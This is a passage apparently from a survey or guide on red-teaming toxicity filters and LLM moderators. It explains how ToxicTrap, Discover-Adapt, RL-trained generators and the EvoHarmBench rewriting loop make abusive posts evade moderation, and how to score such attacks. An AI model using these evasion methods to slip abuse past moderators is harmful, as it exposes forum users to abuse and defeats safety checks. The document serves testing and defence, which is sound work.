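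The goal defines success. In the notation used earlier, the program starts from a toxic seed comment *x* that the filter flags and looks for a text *x′* with

*f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*x′*) = 0.

If the filter scores several harm types separately, the program has to get the text past all of those checks at once. A rewording that hides a threat from the filter but not an insult counts as a failure.

The permitted changes are the edits the program may make. ToxicTrap can insert, delete or swap letters, replace a letter with a look-alike, or replace a word with one of the 20 nearest words on a computer-made map that places words of similar meaning close together.

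The constraints are meant to preserve the meaning. Each replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, a separate model must rate the new sentence as close enough to the old one, and the program should change no more than a tenth of the words.

The search method determines which change to try next. Testing every combination is impractical, since changing just two words in a 20-word comment, with 20 possible replacements for each, gives 76,000 versions. ToxicTrap first masks each word in turn and measures how much the filter's score changes, to find the words that affect it most. It then replaces words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the comment passes the filter or the search reaches its limit. This is called a greedy search because it never reconsiders an earlier choice.

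Bespalov and colleagues attacked three filters, counting only toxic comments that the filter had flagged. The program succeeded on about 99% of comments against two small filters trained on Jigsaw's data, and on 72% against a BERT filter trained on tweets. It needed about 48 queries per comment in each case. It changed about 7% of the words in the Jigsaw comments and 19% in the tweets. The tweet figure exceeded the program's own limit, probably because one word is a large share of a short tweet.

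Giving the attacker more access or a longer search did not always raise its success rate. A version of the attack that ranked words using the model's internal calculations needed only 27 queries per comment against the simplest Jigsaw filter, but succeeded no more often. A slower search that kept several candidates at once raised the success rate on tweets from 72% to 90%, using 442 queries per comment, but gained less than one percentage point against the Jigsaw filters.

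The changes the program was allowed to make mattered more. With word replacements alone, success against the tweet filter was 34% when the program could choose from five neighbours, 67% with 20 and 70% with 50. An attack success rate therefore means little without the attack's settings, and a forum comparing two filters has to attack both with the same settings.

These rates also overstate real evasion. The program checks its own replacements, and Bespalov and colleagues noticed that some of them removed the abuse, particularly those suggested by a language model or a thesaurus. TaeBench, a later collection that reuses ToxicTrap, tries to screen out such cases. Abusers may also never write the odd synonyms that a program finds, just as Reddit users had written none of the look-alike spellings that Le and colleagues checked.

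The results describe small filters from 2023. Against an LLM moderator that returns only a decision, this search would have no score to follow.

### Which source to use

| Source | Cost | Realism | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attacking in rounds | High: paid writers, reviewers and a live filter | Fairly high, although paid writers are not angry users | Wide range of meaning, narrowed by the habits of a small group |
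| Hand-written checklist | High to write, a few dollars to run | Low: short, plain sentences | Fixed, but even across groups and types of abuse |
| Program that edits letters and words | Low: about 48 queries per comment for ToxicTrap | Uneven: some edits look odd or remove the abuse | Unlimited texts, few kinds of change |

A forum with little money should probably begin with a checklist of test cases in its own language, relabelled to match its rules. If the filter misses plain threats or flags people who condemn an insult, it needs fixing or replacing before anyone tests it with attacks. A program that generates attacks is worth adding if outsiders can see the filter's scores, and a person needs to check the program's output.

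People are the best source of attacks when the likely attackers are patient or know the community well. The easiest people to ask are the forum's own moderators, who have read more evasions than any crowd worker. Giving each moderator ten tries against the filter in one afternoon, with some attempts written as replies, would show what a determined member could find, though it would not measure the filter's robustness precisely. It would also give the forum seed comments for language models, which can write far more variants than a few moderators could.

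## Generating attacks with language models

A tester who uses a large language model to write attacks first has to decide whether the model should aim for novelty or persistence. Novelty means finding a type of harm that is new to the filter, such as the first threats on a forum where nearly all the abuse so far has consisted of insults. Persistence means repeatedly rewording one abusive post, guided by the filter's decisions, until a version gets through.

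An adversarial test needs a generator to write the texts, the filter being tested, and a judge to decide whether each text does what the tester wanted. In most recent studies, the generator and the judge are both LLMs.

An early version of this set-up produced the ToxiGen statements that Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used to test commercial filters. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short lists of sentences about one of 13 minority groups and had it write the next sentence. They collected 274,186 statements, about half of them from lists of toxic sentences, and 98.2% contain no swearwords or slurs. For about 14,000 statements, a program chose each word by weighing both how likely GPT-3 was to write it and how harmless the classifier HateBERT would rate the sentence so far.

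In a comparison on 125 prompts, 26.4% of the statements written this way fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of ordinary GPT-3 statements. The steering also made the text milder. Human raters judged 40% of the steered statements from toxic lists to be toxic, compared with 68% of the ordinary ones. Testers still use the dataset. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to test a method for making LLMs less toxic. But the dataset is fixed and comes from an old model, and current filters may have been trained on it.

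### Searching for new harm types

Hartvigsen and colleagues chose the groups and the style of abuse in advance. Lal and colleagues at Google (2024) asked whether a program could find kinds of abuse missing from its examples. As LLMs spread rapidly, people kept discovering new weaknesses in the classifiers that guard forums and chatbots. Developers learned about these weaknesses by paying people to attack a classifier or by waiting for it to fail in use. Programs that generated attacks were cheaper, but they mostly produced variations on attacks developers already knew.

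Lal and colleagues set three conditions for a useful attack. The first two are those of any adversarial example: the new text *x′* must still be toxic, like its seed comment *x*, and the filter must get it wrong. The third adds novelty. If *D*(*x*) is the set of harm types in *x*, the new text must satisfy

*D*(*x′*) ⊃ *D*(*x*),

which means that it has every harm type of the seed and at least one more.

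If the seed insults a politician, a better-hidden insult to the same politician may fool the filter, but it fails the test because it adds no new type of harm. A rewrite that also attacks the politician's religion could pass.

Lal and colleagues took seeds from a part of CivilComments with 97,320 comments, of which 7,671 were toxic. In the toxic comments, raters had marked 5,769 insults, 664 identity attacks, 525 obscene comments, 224 threats and 201 sexually explicit comments. Lal and colleagues held out one of these five harm types at a time. To hold out threats, for example, they drew 25 seeds that contained no threat, had each method generate attacks from them, and counted how many of the results contained a threat. This test is looser than the formal condition, because a generated text could lose the seed's harm type and still count.

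The filter was Perspective's toxicity classifier. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, generated the texts with its safety filters off. It also judged each one by answering a yes-or-no question about whether the text contained the held-out type.

The main comparison covers three methods. The simplest replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, an electronic thesaurus. Polyjuice, a tool from 2021, uses the older model GPT-2 to make eight kinds of edit, such as negating a sentence, deleting part of it or reordering its phrases. Lal and colleagues designed the third, Discover-Adapt. In this method, PaLM 2 first lists kinds of toxicity that people meet on forums, then rewrites the seed to fit one of them and be harder to detect. In one successful case, a jibe about somebody's political sympathies became an attack on women.

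Word substitution fooled Perspective in 6 to 20% of cases, depending on the held-out type. Polyjuice managed 35 to 49% and Discover-Adapt 22 to 32%. Few texts both fooled Perspective and contained the held-out type:

| Held-out type | Judge found it: word substitution | Judge found it: Polyjuice | Judge found it: Discover-Adapt | Also fooled Perspective (best method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 10.0% | 7.4% | 26.0% | 5.0% (Discover-Adapt) |
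| Sexually explicit | 16.0% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% (Discover-Adapt) |
| Insult | 24.0% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 3.6% (Discover-Adapt) |
| Obscene | 34.0% | 13.8% | 17.6% | 2.0% (word substitution) |
| Threat | 18.0% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 5.4% (Polyjuice) |

Lal and colleagues tried more methods with identity attacks held out. When they simply told PaLM 2 to make the comment harder to detect, the result evaded Perspective 48.2% of the time. Asking it to explain first why the comment was toxic raised the rate to 57.2%, the highest in the paper. But only 3.8% of those texts contained an identity attack, and none of those attacks evaded Perspective. Models prompted to hide the seed comment's insult tend to keep that insult.

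### How far to trust the 5% figure

The figures for word substitution look odd. Swapping words for synonyms can hardly turn an insult into a threat, yet PaLM 2 found threats in 18% of those texts and obscenity in 34%. Some of the seeds may have contained harm types that the raters had not marked. PaLM 2 also made mistakes. Lal and colleagues found that its answers matched the raters' labels 76% of the time for insults and between 79% and 86% for the other types.

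Word substitution therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the test detects a new harm type when the program has added none. Discover-Adapt exceeded that rate only for identity attacks, probably because about half of the entries in PaLM 2's list are prejudices against groups, such as racism and ageism, and none is about sexual or obscene language. Lal and colleagues also tried three versions of the method on identity attacks and found them in 13.4%, 19.8% and 26% of texts. The main comparison uses the highest figure.

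The samples were small as well. Each percentage is an average over ten random draws of 50 texts, so one text is two percentage points of a draw. The best result, 5.4%, is fewer than three texts in 50, and the gap between Discover-Adapt's 5.0% and Polyjuice's 2.8% on identity attacks is about one text in 50. All the texts for a held-out type come from the same 25 seeds, and a different 25 might have changed the ranking. The paper also gives Discover-Adapt the same success rate and spread for identity attacks as for threats, so one may be a copying error.

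More seriously, Lal and colleagues do not report checking that the new texts were still toxic, which was their first condition. Polyjuice can negate or delete the offensive part of a comment, and if Perspective then passes the harmless result, the test counts it as a successful attack. They also do not say that they kept only seeds that Perspective had flagged. If Perspective already missed some seeds, those would count as successes with hardly any rewording. Both problems would inflate the success rates.

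Lal and colleagues kept each harm type out of the seeds, but these types were not new to Perspective, which gives separate scores for identity attacks, insults and threats. Their experiment therefore shows how far a generator can move away from its examples, but not how a filter responds to a kind of abuse that nobody has labelled.

The joint rates are mostly close to what we would expect if fooling the filter and adding a harm type were independent. For identity attacks, Discover-Adapt fooled Perspective 21.6% of the time and added the type 26.0% of the time. The product of these rates is 5.6%, close to the observed 5.0%. Obscenity is the exception, with an expected rate of 5.7% but an observed rate of 1.2%, presumably because obscene words are among the easiest for Perspective to catch. A generator that did better at either task would therefore raise the joint rate for most harm types.

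A rate of 5% would not be bad for a forum if it were real. A thousand generated comments would cost very little and contain about 50 useful ones. But reading all thousand would be expensive, and it would be necessary because a judge that is wrong about one time in five can't pick out the 50. Lal and colleagues concluded that such methods still need a lot of human work. They said PaLM 2's most common error was failing to write the requested kind of abuse. Newer LLMs follow instructions better, so the same method would probably do better today, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a forum filter.

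### Later work on novelty

Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem, mainly for chatbots. *Active Attacks* (2025) trains a program to write varied prompts that draw harmful answers from an LLM, rewarding it when a safety classifier recognises the harm. The program still found varied prompts when the researchers used another classifier. Testing a forum filter requires harmful text that the classifier fails to recognise, so the method would need a different judge of harm.

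A filter may catch types of harm that were absent from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier for chatbot prompts that was tested on risk topics excluded from its training. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, where it was 62.2%. Forum filters could do worse, because dangerous requests to a chatbot may have more in common with each other than an insult has with a coded slur. A forum that trains its own filter could easily run the same experiment by removing one harm type from the training data, retraining, and counting how many examples of that type the filter misses.

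Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, look for new harm types in live traffic instead of asking an LLM to imagine them. Their system updates a filter that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, sells to businesses with chatbots. A program turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the ten most similar examples in the filter's training data. The novelty score is the average of

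1 − cos *θ*

over those ten, where *θ* is the angle between the two lists. A conversation on a familiar subject has close neighbours and scores near 0. The system keeps anything that scores higher than 99% of the training data does against itself, and groups similar conversations together. If a group has at least 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless new subject or noise.

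Once staff confirm a new type of harm, several LLMs write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless ones cover the same subject, so the filter can't simply learn to block the topic. For gambling, they include texts that discourage it. Ming and colleagues report that the system adapted to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, and handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over.

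Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper, and the product guards chatbots. A forum could still use the novelty score, though this would take some extra reading. On a forum with a million posts a day that resemble the training data, flagging 1% would mean 10,000 posts, so the grouping step matters. The score would also flag every new subject in the news, and would miss a new kind of abuse if fewer than 30 similar posts appeared. Even at Sangfor, customer complaints revealed most new types of harm. Members' reports will probably remain a forum's main way of finding new kinds of abuse too.

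### Rewriting until a post gets through

Research on persistence has moved faster, because the program can use the filter's decisions to check its progress. *Language Evolution for Evading Social Media Regulation via LLM-based Multi-agent Simulation* (2024) had LLMs pass information to each other while another LLM acted as moderator and blocked messages that broke its rules. *Simulation of Language Evolution under Regulated Social Media Platforms* (2025) continued that work and stressed the conflict between getting past the moderator and being understood, which Fillies and colleagues measured with code words.

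A tester can also train the generator in advance to evade a filter, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) did this with LLaMA-13B. The share of successful attacks rose from 64.3% to 90.2% against the classifier that supplied the reward. It rose only from 58.3% to 62.9% against an OpenAI model not used in training, so most of the gain was specific to the classifier the generator had trained against.

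Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, used a similar method in Chinese. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write abusive replies to posts. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight replies to each post, and each reply earned a point if GPT-4o-mini judged it safe and lost a point if not. Replies earned extra credit for being natural, indirect and still abusive. Finally, small models disguised some of the characters. Kang and colleagues then tested the results on seven filters not used in the training.

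Among replies that a separate check had found toxic, the filters missed 59.5% after the first stage, 68.4% after reinforcement learning and 69.5% after the disguises. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than these percentages suggest, because it also raised the number of toxic replies from 725 to 1,055 out of 1,361 attempts. The share of all attempts that were both toxic and missed therefore rose from about 32% to 53%.

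The disguises added little, and human raters found the disguised replies less natural (3.59 out of 5, down from 4.20). A tester who has to choose should therefore spend more effort on indirect abuse than on altered characters. The two commercial moderation services, from Tencent and Baidu, missed more than 91% of the final replies, while the LLMs missed 42% to 79%. The seven filters received each reply without the post it answered, which makes indirect abuse harder to recognise than it would be for a moderator reading the thread.

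### EvoHarmBench

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, is the most direct test of persistence against LLM moderators. The team collected 5,002 posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories of about a thousand each: abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that lures people to other sites. Professional moderators wrote down what each post meant and how its author had disguised it.

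Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings. The attack works on a whole cluster at a time, because they wanted to find methods of evasion that someone could reuse. It runs as a loop:

1. An LLM rewrites every post in the cluster by following one shared set of instructions.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewritten post and gives a reason. Another LLM compares the rewritten post with the original and scores from 1 to 5 how much of the harmful meaning survives.
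3. A third LLM studies the results and proposes new instructions. They replace the old ones only if they get a higher score on the same posts.

The loop runs for 12 rounds. Jian and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp for all three attacking roles because it was less likely than the leading models to refuse.

The score has to reward evasion without rewarding posts that have become harmless or unreadable. For each post, let *b* be 1 if the moderator passes it and 0 if not, and let *c* be the meaning score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cluster's score is the average of *b* × *c*. For example, if the moderator blocks one post in a cluster of four and passes three with meaning scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the cluster scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.31. The published success rate is the share of all posts that the moderator passes and whose meaning score is at least 0.5, which here is two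 out of four.

Jian and colleagues tested 13 moderators. Seven were large commercial or open models, and the other six were small open models. To see how much the loop added, they also gave the seven large models the original posts without any rewriting:

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Missed after 12 rounds | Abusive posts missed after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
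| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The attack roughly doubled the number of misses for every model. The last column is the most relevant for a forum whose main problem is insults, since four fifths of the posts are advertising, gambling, pornography or spam. Abuse was the hardest category to hide, but the loop still got 62.5% of it past the average large model. The small models missed 91.2% of all posts and 95.3% of the abusive ones.

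Jian and colleagues present the comparison with unchanged posts as the effect of repeated attempts, but it also includes the effect of rewriting. A single rewrite by an LLM would presumably have fooled the moderators more often than the original post did. The researchers report that success rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, so an attacker would get much of the benefit from a handful of tries. A forum that suspends people after a few removals could therefore still be exposed.

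### What the attacker model contributes

The attacking model affected the results more than the moderator did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp got 73.0% of posts through, compared with 39.9% for Qwen3-32B, an open model, and 12.3% for GPT-5.5. For abusive posts, the rates were 48.3%, 24.0% and 1.2%, respectively. GPT-5.5 refused, added a warning or wrote something harmless in response to 79.5% of the requests.

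A forum that tests its filter with a commercial model trained to avoid toxic output could easily mistake the filter for robust, because the model may not have attempted many of the attacks. Before trusting a low success rate, a tester should read a sample of the outputs and count how many are real attempts.

Jian and colleagues also took a thousand final posts tuned against one moderator and gave them unchanged to another, testing every combination of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 48.7% and 55.4% got through, compared with 72% to 77% for the original target. Attacks on LLM moderators therefore carry over from one filter to another, as disguised spellings did for Ye and colleagues. If attackers practised on a public model, the forum's logs would not record their practice attempts, so a rule that suspends people after several removals would catch far fewer of them.

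### Fine-tuning on ordinary posts

Jian and colleagues tested whether forums could solve the problem by training a small model on their own moderation decisions. They fine-tuned three small models, each on 5,000 real posts from a moderation platform, half harmful and half harmless, in the same five categories. Then they ran the full attack on the original and fine-tuned versions.

| Model | All posts missed: original | All posts missed: fine-tuned | Abusive posts missed: original | Abusive posts missed: fine-tuned |
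|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% | 96.8% | 97.0% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved overall, and most of its gain came from pornographic posts, where misses fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. When the team repeated the attack three times on 20 clusters, a model's average result typically changed by less than a point between runs, so the improvement is probably real but small. The attack also adapted anew to each fine-tuned model, so it could find weaknesses that the training had not fixed.

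This is evidence against relying on ordinary labelled posts. The 5,000 posts were not collected by attacking the model, so it does not show that training on attacks is useless. Three small models and one training recipe are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

### Limits of EvoHarmBench

The posts are all in Chinese. Chinese writers can swap characters that sound or look alike, or split a character into its parts, while English writers have fewer such tricks. Jian and colleagues expect the weakness to appear in other languages but have not tested that.

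Every post had also passed a real platform's moderation before the test, which explains why leading LLMs missed 38.4% of the posts even without rewriting. The miss rate on ordinary abuse would be lower before rewriting, and might be lower after it too.

The attacker in this test has more information than most forum members because it receives the moderator's reason for each decision, and a written reason can show exactly which phrase got the post flagged. Someone whose post disappears without explanation would learn much more slowly. The loop also tunes its instructions on the same posts it uses to measure success, so the paper does not show how well those instructions would work on new posts of the same kind.

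An LLM judges whether each rewrite keeps the harmful meaning of the original post. The LLM is given the original, but forum readers don't see it, so some rewrites that the LLM counts as readable might puzzle them. People checked 438 rewrites that had got past a moderator. They considered 228 (84%) of the 272 that the LLM had accepted as still harmful to be harmful, along with 128 (77%) of the 166 that it had rejected.

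The success rates that Jian and colleagues report may not be the conservative lower bound they claim. If 84% of the counted successes are real, the 80.3% average falls to about 67%. The rejected rewrites would raise it again only if they got past the moderator, and they don't report how many did. If all the remaining posts had, the total would be about 83%. The true average for the large models is probably between 67% and 83%, still far above the 38.4% for unchanged posts.

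The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it can't measure false alarms, and a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Jian and colleagues also instructed the moderators to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. A stricter policy would have blocked more attacks and, no doubt, more harmless posts.

Differences like these may explain why Qwen3-8B missed 46.7% of the abusive replies that Kang and colleagues generated but 93.2% of the abusive posts in EvoHarmBench. Kang and colleagues never tuned their attacks against the model, while Jian and colleagues gave the attacker 12 rounds to do so. Neither study reports how many harmless posts the model flagged under the instructions it received, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a stricter policy.

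OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have replaced the models in the table. The newer models may resist this attack better, though attackers can also use better models to write their attacks. The percentages will soon be out of date. A forum can run the loop against any moderator, so the loop is more useful to it than the published figures.

### Running the loop on a forum

A forum that runs its own version can fix several of these weaknesses. It can start from abusive posts that its filter caught, so that every success is a real change in the filter's decision. It can hide the moderator's reasons from the attacking model and limit the number of rounds to what a real account could attempt before being banned. It can tune the attack on half the posts and measure success on the other half. It can also rewrite harmless posts, such as complaints that quote an insult, in the same way to see whether the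 filter starts flagging posts for unusual wording.

Testing 100 posts over five rounds takes 500 filter decisions, which would cost about 50 cents at the price *Beyond the Flag* gives for Claude Haiku 4.5. The attacking model adds perhaps a few dollars. An open model is the practical choice for the attacker because a commercial one may refuse most of the work. Running the open model on the forum's own hardware also keeps members' posts from going to another company.

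Finding novel attacks is harder to automate, and I would not run a search like Discover-Adapt until a better judge exists. The forum's moderators can instead list harm types based on members' reports and incidents on similar forums. An LLM can then write examples of each type for the filter to score, along with harmless texts on the same subject. If the filter misses a type outright, the persistence loop is unnecessary for that type because an attacker would get through on the first try.

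## Checking and scoring the attacks

When a rewritten post gets past a toxicity filter, the filter may have made a mistake, or the rewrite may no longer be abusive. A program that checks only the filter's decision can't distinguish these cases. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment about "incompetent idiots running Seattle", which a program changed to "capable geeks running Seattle". The filter was right to pass the new version, but the program recorded a successful attack.

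### Successes that are no longer abuse

Shen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 120 machine-written hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate had all flagged, and reworded them with five programs. Then three of the researchers read up to 30 results for each pairing of program and detector, and decided whether each text was still hateful towards the same group. These are the results for OpenAI's service, with the last column calculated from the other two:

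| Program | What it changes | Got past the filter | Of those, still hateful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 97.4% | 92.6% | about 90% |
| Paraphrase | Whole sentences | 93.9% | 44.4% | about 42% |
| PWWS | Words | 90.3% | 83.3% | about 75% |
| TextBugger | Letters and words | 83.3% | 88.5% | about 74% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 72.8% | 87.5% | about 64% |

The paraphrasing program ranked second by raw success but last after harmless rewrites were excluded. It also ranked last against the other two detectors.

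Most of the texts that stopped being hateful had lost the words that named the group, so Shen and colleagues reran TextFooler without letting it change those words. Its raw success rate against Perspective fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, but the share still hateful rose from 73.3% to 95.4%. The share of attempts that both fooled Perspective and stayed hateful rose from about 71% to 81%, so the restricted attack was better despite its lower raw success rate.

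Their question was stricter than a forum's would be. A rewrite counted as a failure if its insult was aimed at someone else or at no particular identity, although a forum would probably still want to remove it.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, came closer to the question a forum faces by having five crowd workers rate the toxicity of each altered comment from 1 to 5 without seeing the original. About 81% of the comments were still toxic by the median rating. When they did the same with altered film reviews and tweets about climate change, only about half kept their original sentiment. Changing one word can reverse a review, but a toxic comment often contains more than one insult.

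People also misjudge texts that nobody has altered. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about altered and unaltered reviews. The answers differed from the original label 28% of the time for altered reviews and 11% of the time for unaltered ones, so the alterations account for only about 17 points. A forum should mix some unaltered seed comments into the texts its readers check, so that it doesn't blame the attack for seeds those readers never thought abusive.

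### Filtering a million attacks

People cannot read every attack when programs write hundreds of thousands of them, so Zhu and colleagues at Amazon built a sequence of automatic checks. They ran 25 attack recipes (20 versions of ToxicTrap and five older programs, including the four named in the table above) against three small filters, starting from Wikipedia comments in the Jigsaw data and from a set of offensive tweets. This produced 936,742 texts that fooled one of the filters.

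The first check removed duplicates, the second removed texts with bad grammar, and the third used a trained model to remove texts that no person would plausibly write. The last check kept a text only if two models both judged it still toxic. After each check, people read a random sample of 200 texts.

| After this step | Texts left | People judged toxic | People judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
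| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Bad grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic text removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

Only the last step changed the toxic share. With samples of 200, chance alone can produce a difference of about 5.5 points, so the 5.6-point rise is only just convincing.

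The last step was also wasteful. If the human samples are accurate, it removed about 104,000 of the roughly 353,000 toxic texts that reached it, along with some 33,000 harmless ones. At least one of the two models had failed to recognise each of the lost toxic texts, so they probably include many of the best disguises. A filter tested on the remaining texts may look more robust than it is.

The grammar check is an odd choice for a forum, where real abuse is often ungrammatical. The two models and the human readers also worked from different definitions. One model judged whether a text contained "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", while the readers' instructions counted a polite request for sex advice as toxic. A forum that copies this method should give its own rules to both the models and the readers.

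### Four filters and two kinds of error

Zhu and colleagues then sent part of the collection to four filters they had not used to make it: the first version of Meta's Llama Guard, an older OpenAI moderation model, the open model Detoxify, and NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for adding safety rules to an LLM, which here used GPT-3.5.

They also built a test for false alarms by running the recipes in reverse. The programs changed harmless texts until a small filter flagged them. This produced 102,667 texts, but only 4,193 remained after the same sequence of checks. The toxicity check removed nine tenths of the texts that reached it. Either the programs had often turned harmless comments into abusive ones, or the judging models made the same mistakes as the small filters. It is hard to say which, because the human samples in the table covered only the toxic collection.

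These are the results on texts made from Wikipedia comments. There were 38,539 altered toxic texts and 1,575 altered harmless ones.

| Filter | Missed, before alteration | Missed, after alteration | False alarms on altered harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9% | 60.3% |
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% |

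Of the four filters, NeMo Guardrails does best on misses and Llama Guard does best on false alarms, so neither measure alone is enough to rank them. The results rule out only Detoxify, because OpenAI's model and NeMo Guardrails both beat it on both measures.

The choice among the other three depends on how much each kind of error harms the forum. The comparisons here assume that the forum receives equal numbers of altered toxic and altered harmless texts. NeMo Guardrails misses 12.7 fewer toxic texts per hundred than OpenAI's model but raises 26.9 more false alarms per hundred harmless texts, so it is better if a miss does more than about 2.1 times the damage of a false alarm. Llama Guard is better than OpenAI's model only if a false alarm does more than about 1.9 times the damage of a miss.

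Llama Guard missed 43.8% of the unaltered toxic comments, presumably because Meta built it to check conversations with chatbots, where rudeness matters less. The attack raised that rate by about 33 percentage points. OpenAI's model missed slightly fewer of the altered texts than of the originals. The attack is very unlikely to have made abuse easier to detect. More likely, the last check removed borderline comments that the model would have missed anyway.

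Detoxify's 81.3% probably makes it look worse than it is. Its developers trained it on Jigsaw's data, which Zhu and colleagues also used to train two of their small filters, so it is likely to share the mistakes that the programs were searching for. On the 126 harmless texts made from tweets, it raised only three false alarms. These figures don't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless posts, which would be far lower.

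All four filters are old versions, so a forum can't use the table to choose one today. OpenAI has since replaced the model tested. When Becker and colleagues repeated Shen's attacks on the newer model, most of the attacks succeeded less often, but even the weakest, DeepWordBug, got 71% of its texts past the filter. They add that the new model was plausibly right to pass some of these texts, because the altered wording no longer clearly attacked a protected group.

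### What the success rate is a share of

Suppose a tester has 1,000 abusive seed comments and the filter catches 900 of them. A program rewrites those 900, and 450 of the rewrites get past the filter. Human readers find that 90 of the 450 are no longer abusive, which leaves 360 real successes. Suppose also that the 450 rewrites the filter still catches are all abusive. The same experiment then supports all of these figures:

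| What the tester counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that passed | 900 seeds the filter had caught | 50% |
| Rewrites that passed and are still abusive | 900 seeds the filter had caught | 40% |
| Rewrites that passed | All 1,000 seeds | 45% |
| Rewrites that passed and are still abusive | 810 rewrites that are still abusive | 44% |
| Abusive texts that passed, rewritten or not | All 1,000 seeds | 46% |
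| Correct decisions | 360 real successes | 0% |

Researchers have published most of these rates under the name "attack success rate" or a similar one. Asthana and colleagues attacked only toxic comments that the filter had caught, which gives the 50%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" rate from human judgments of whether the meaning survived, which is close to the 40%. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides by all the sampled texts, which gives the 45%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which here is 90% minus 45%, also 45. Kang and colleagues divide by the texts that a separate judge confirmed as toxic, as in the 44%.

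The 40% measures how often the attack gets a caught comment past the filter, and the 46% measures the share of all the abusive comments that forum readers would see. A tester needs both to compare filters. A second filter might catch only 500 of the 1,000 seeds and then miss valid rewrites of 150 of those. Its valid success rate would be 30%, which looks better than 40%, but 650 abusive comments would get past it instead of 460.

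A filter scores 0% on texts that the tester selected for having beaten it, so that score doesn't measure how robust the filter is. Dinan and colleagues note that their original filter scored zero on all three rounds of attacks for this reason. If another filter scores 40% on the same texts, it may be more robust, or it may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. To compare the two fairly, the tester has to run new attacks against each one.

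Counting attempts instead of seeds can change the result even more. If a program writes five versions of each of the 900 comments and 900 of the 4,500 versions pass, the rate per attempt is 20%. The share of comments with at least one successful version could be anywhere from 20%, if the 900 versions all came from 180 comments, to 100%, if one came from each comment. If every version had the same independent chance of passing, the share would be about 67%.

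### Using a model as the judge

A language model can check far more rewrites than people can, but its mistakes directly affect the success rate. Most of the evidence about such judges comes from tests of chatbots, where the judge decides whether an answer is harmful. Judging a forum post is a different task, but mistakes affect the success rate in the same way.

Let *v* be the true share of attacks that succeed, *s* the share of real successes that the judge accepts and *w* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The rate that the tester reports will be, on average,

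*sv* + *w*(1 − *v*).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example with two systems that both fail against exactly half of the attacks. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each system's answers. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough. If people label a sample of the texts that the judge accepted and a sample of those that it rejected, the tester can estimate *s* and *w* and recover

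*v* = (reported rate − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

In the first case, *s* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.3, so the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. The tester has to repeat this for each filter and each attack program, since the judge's errors may differ between them.

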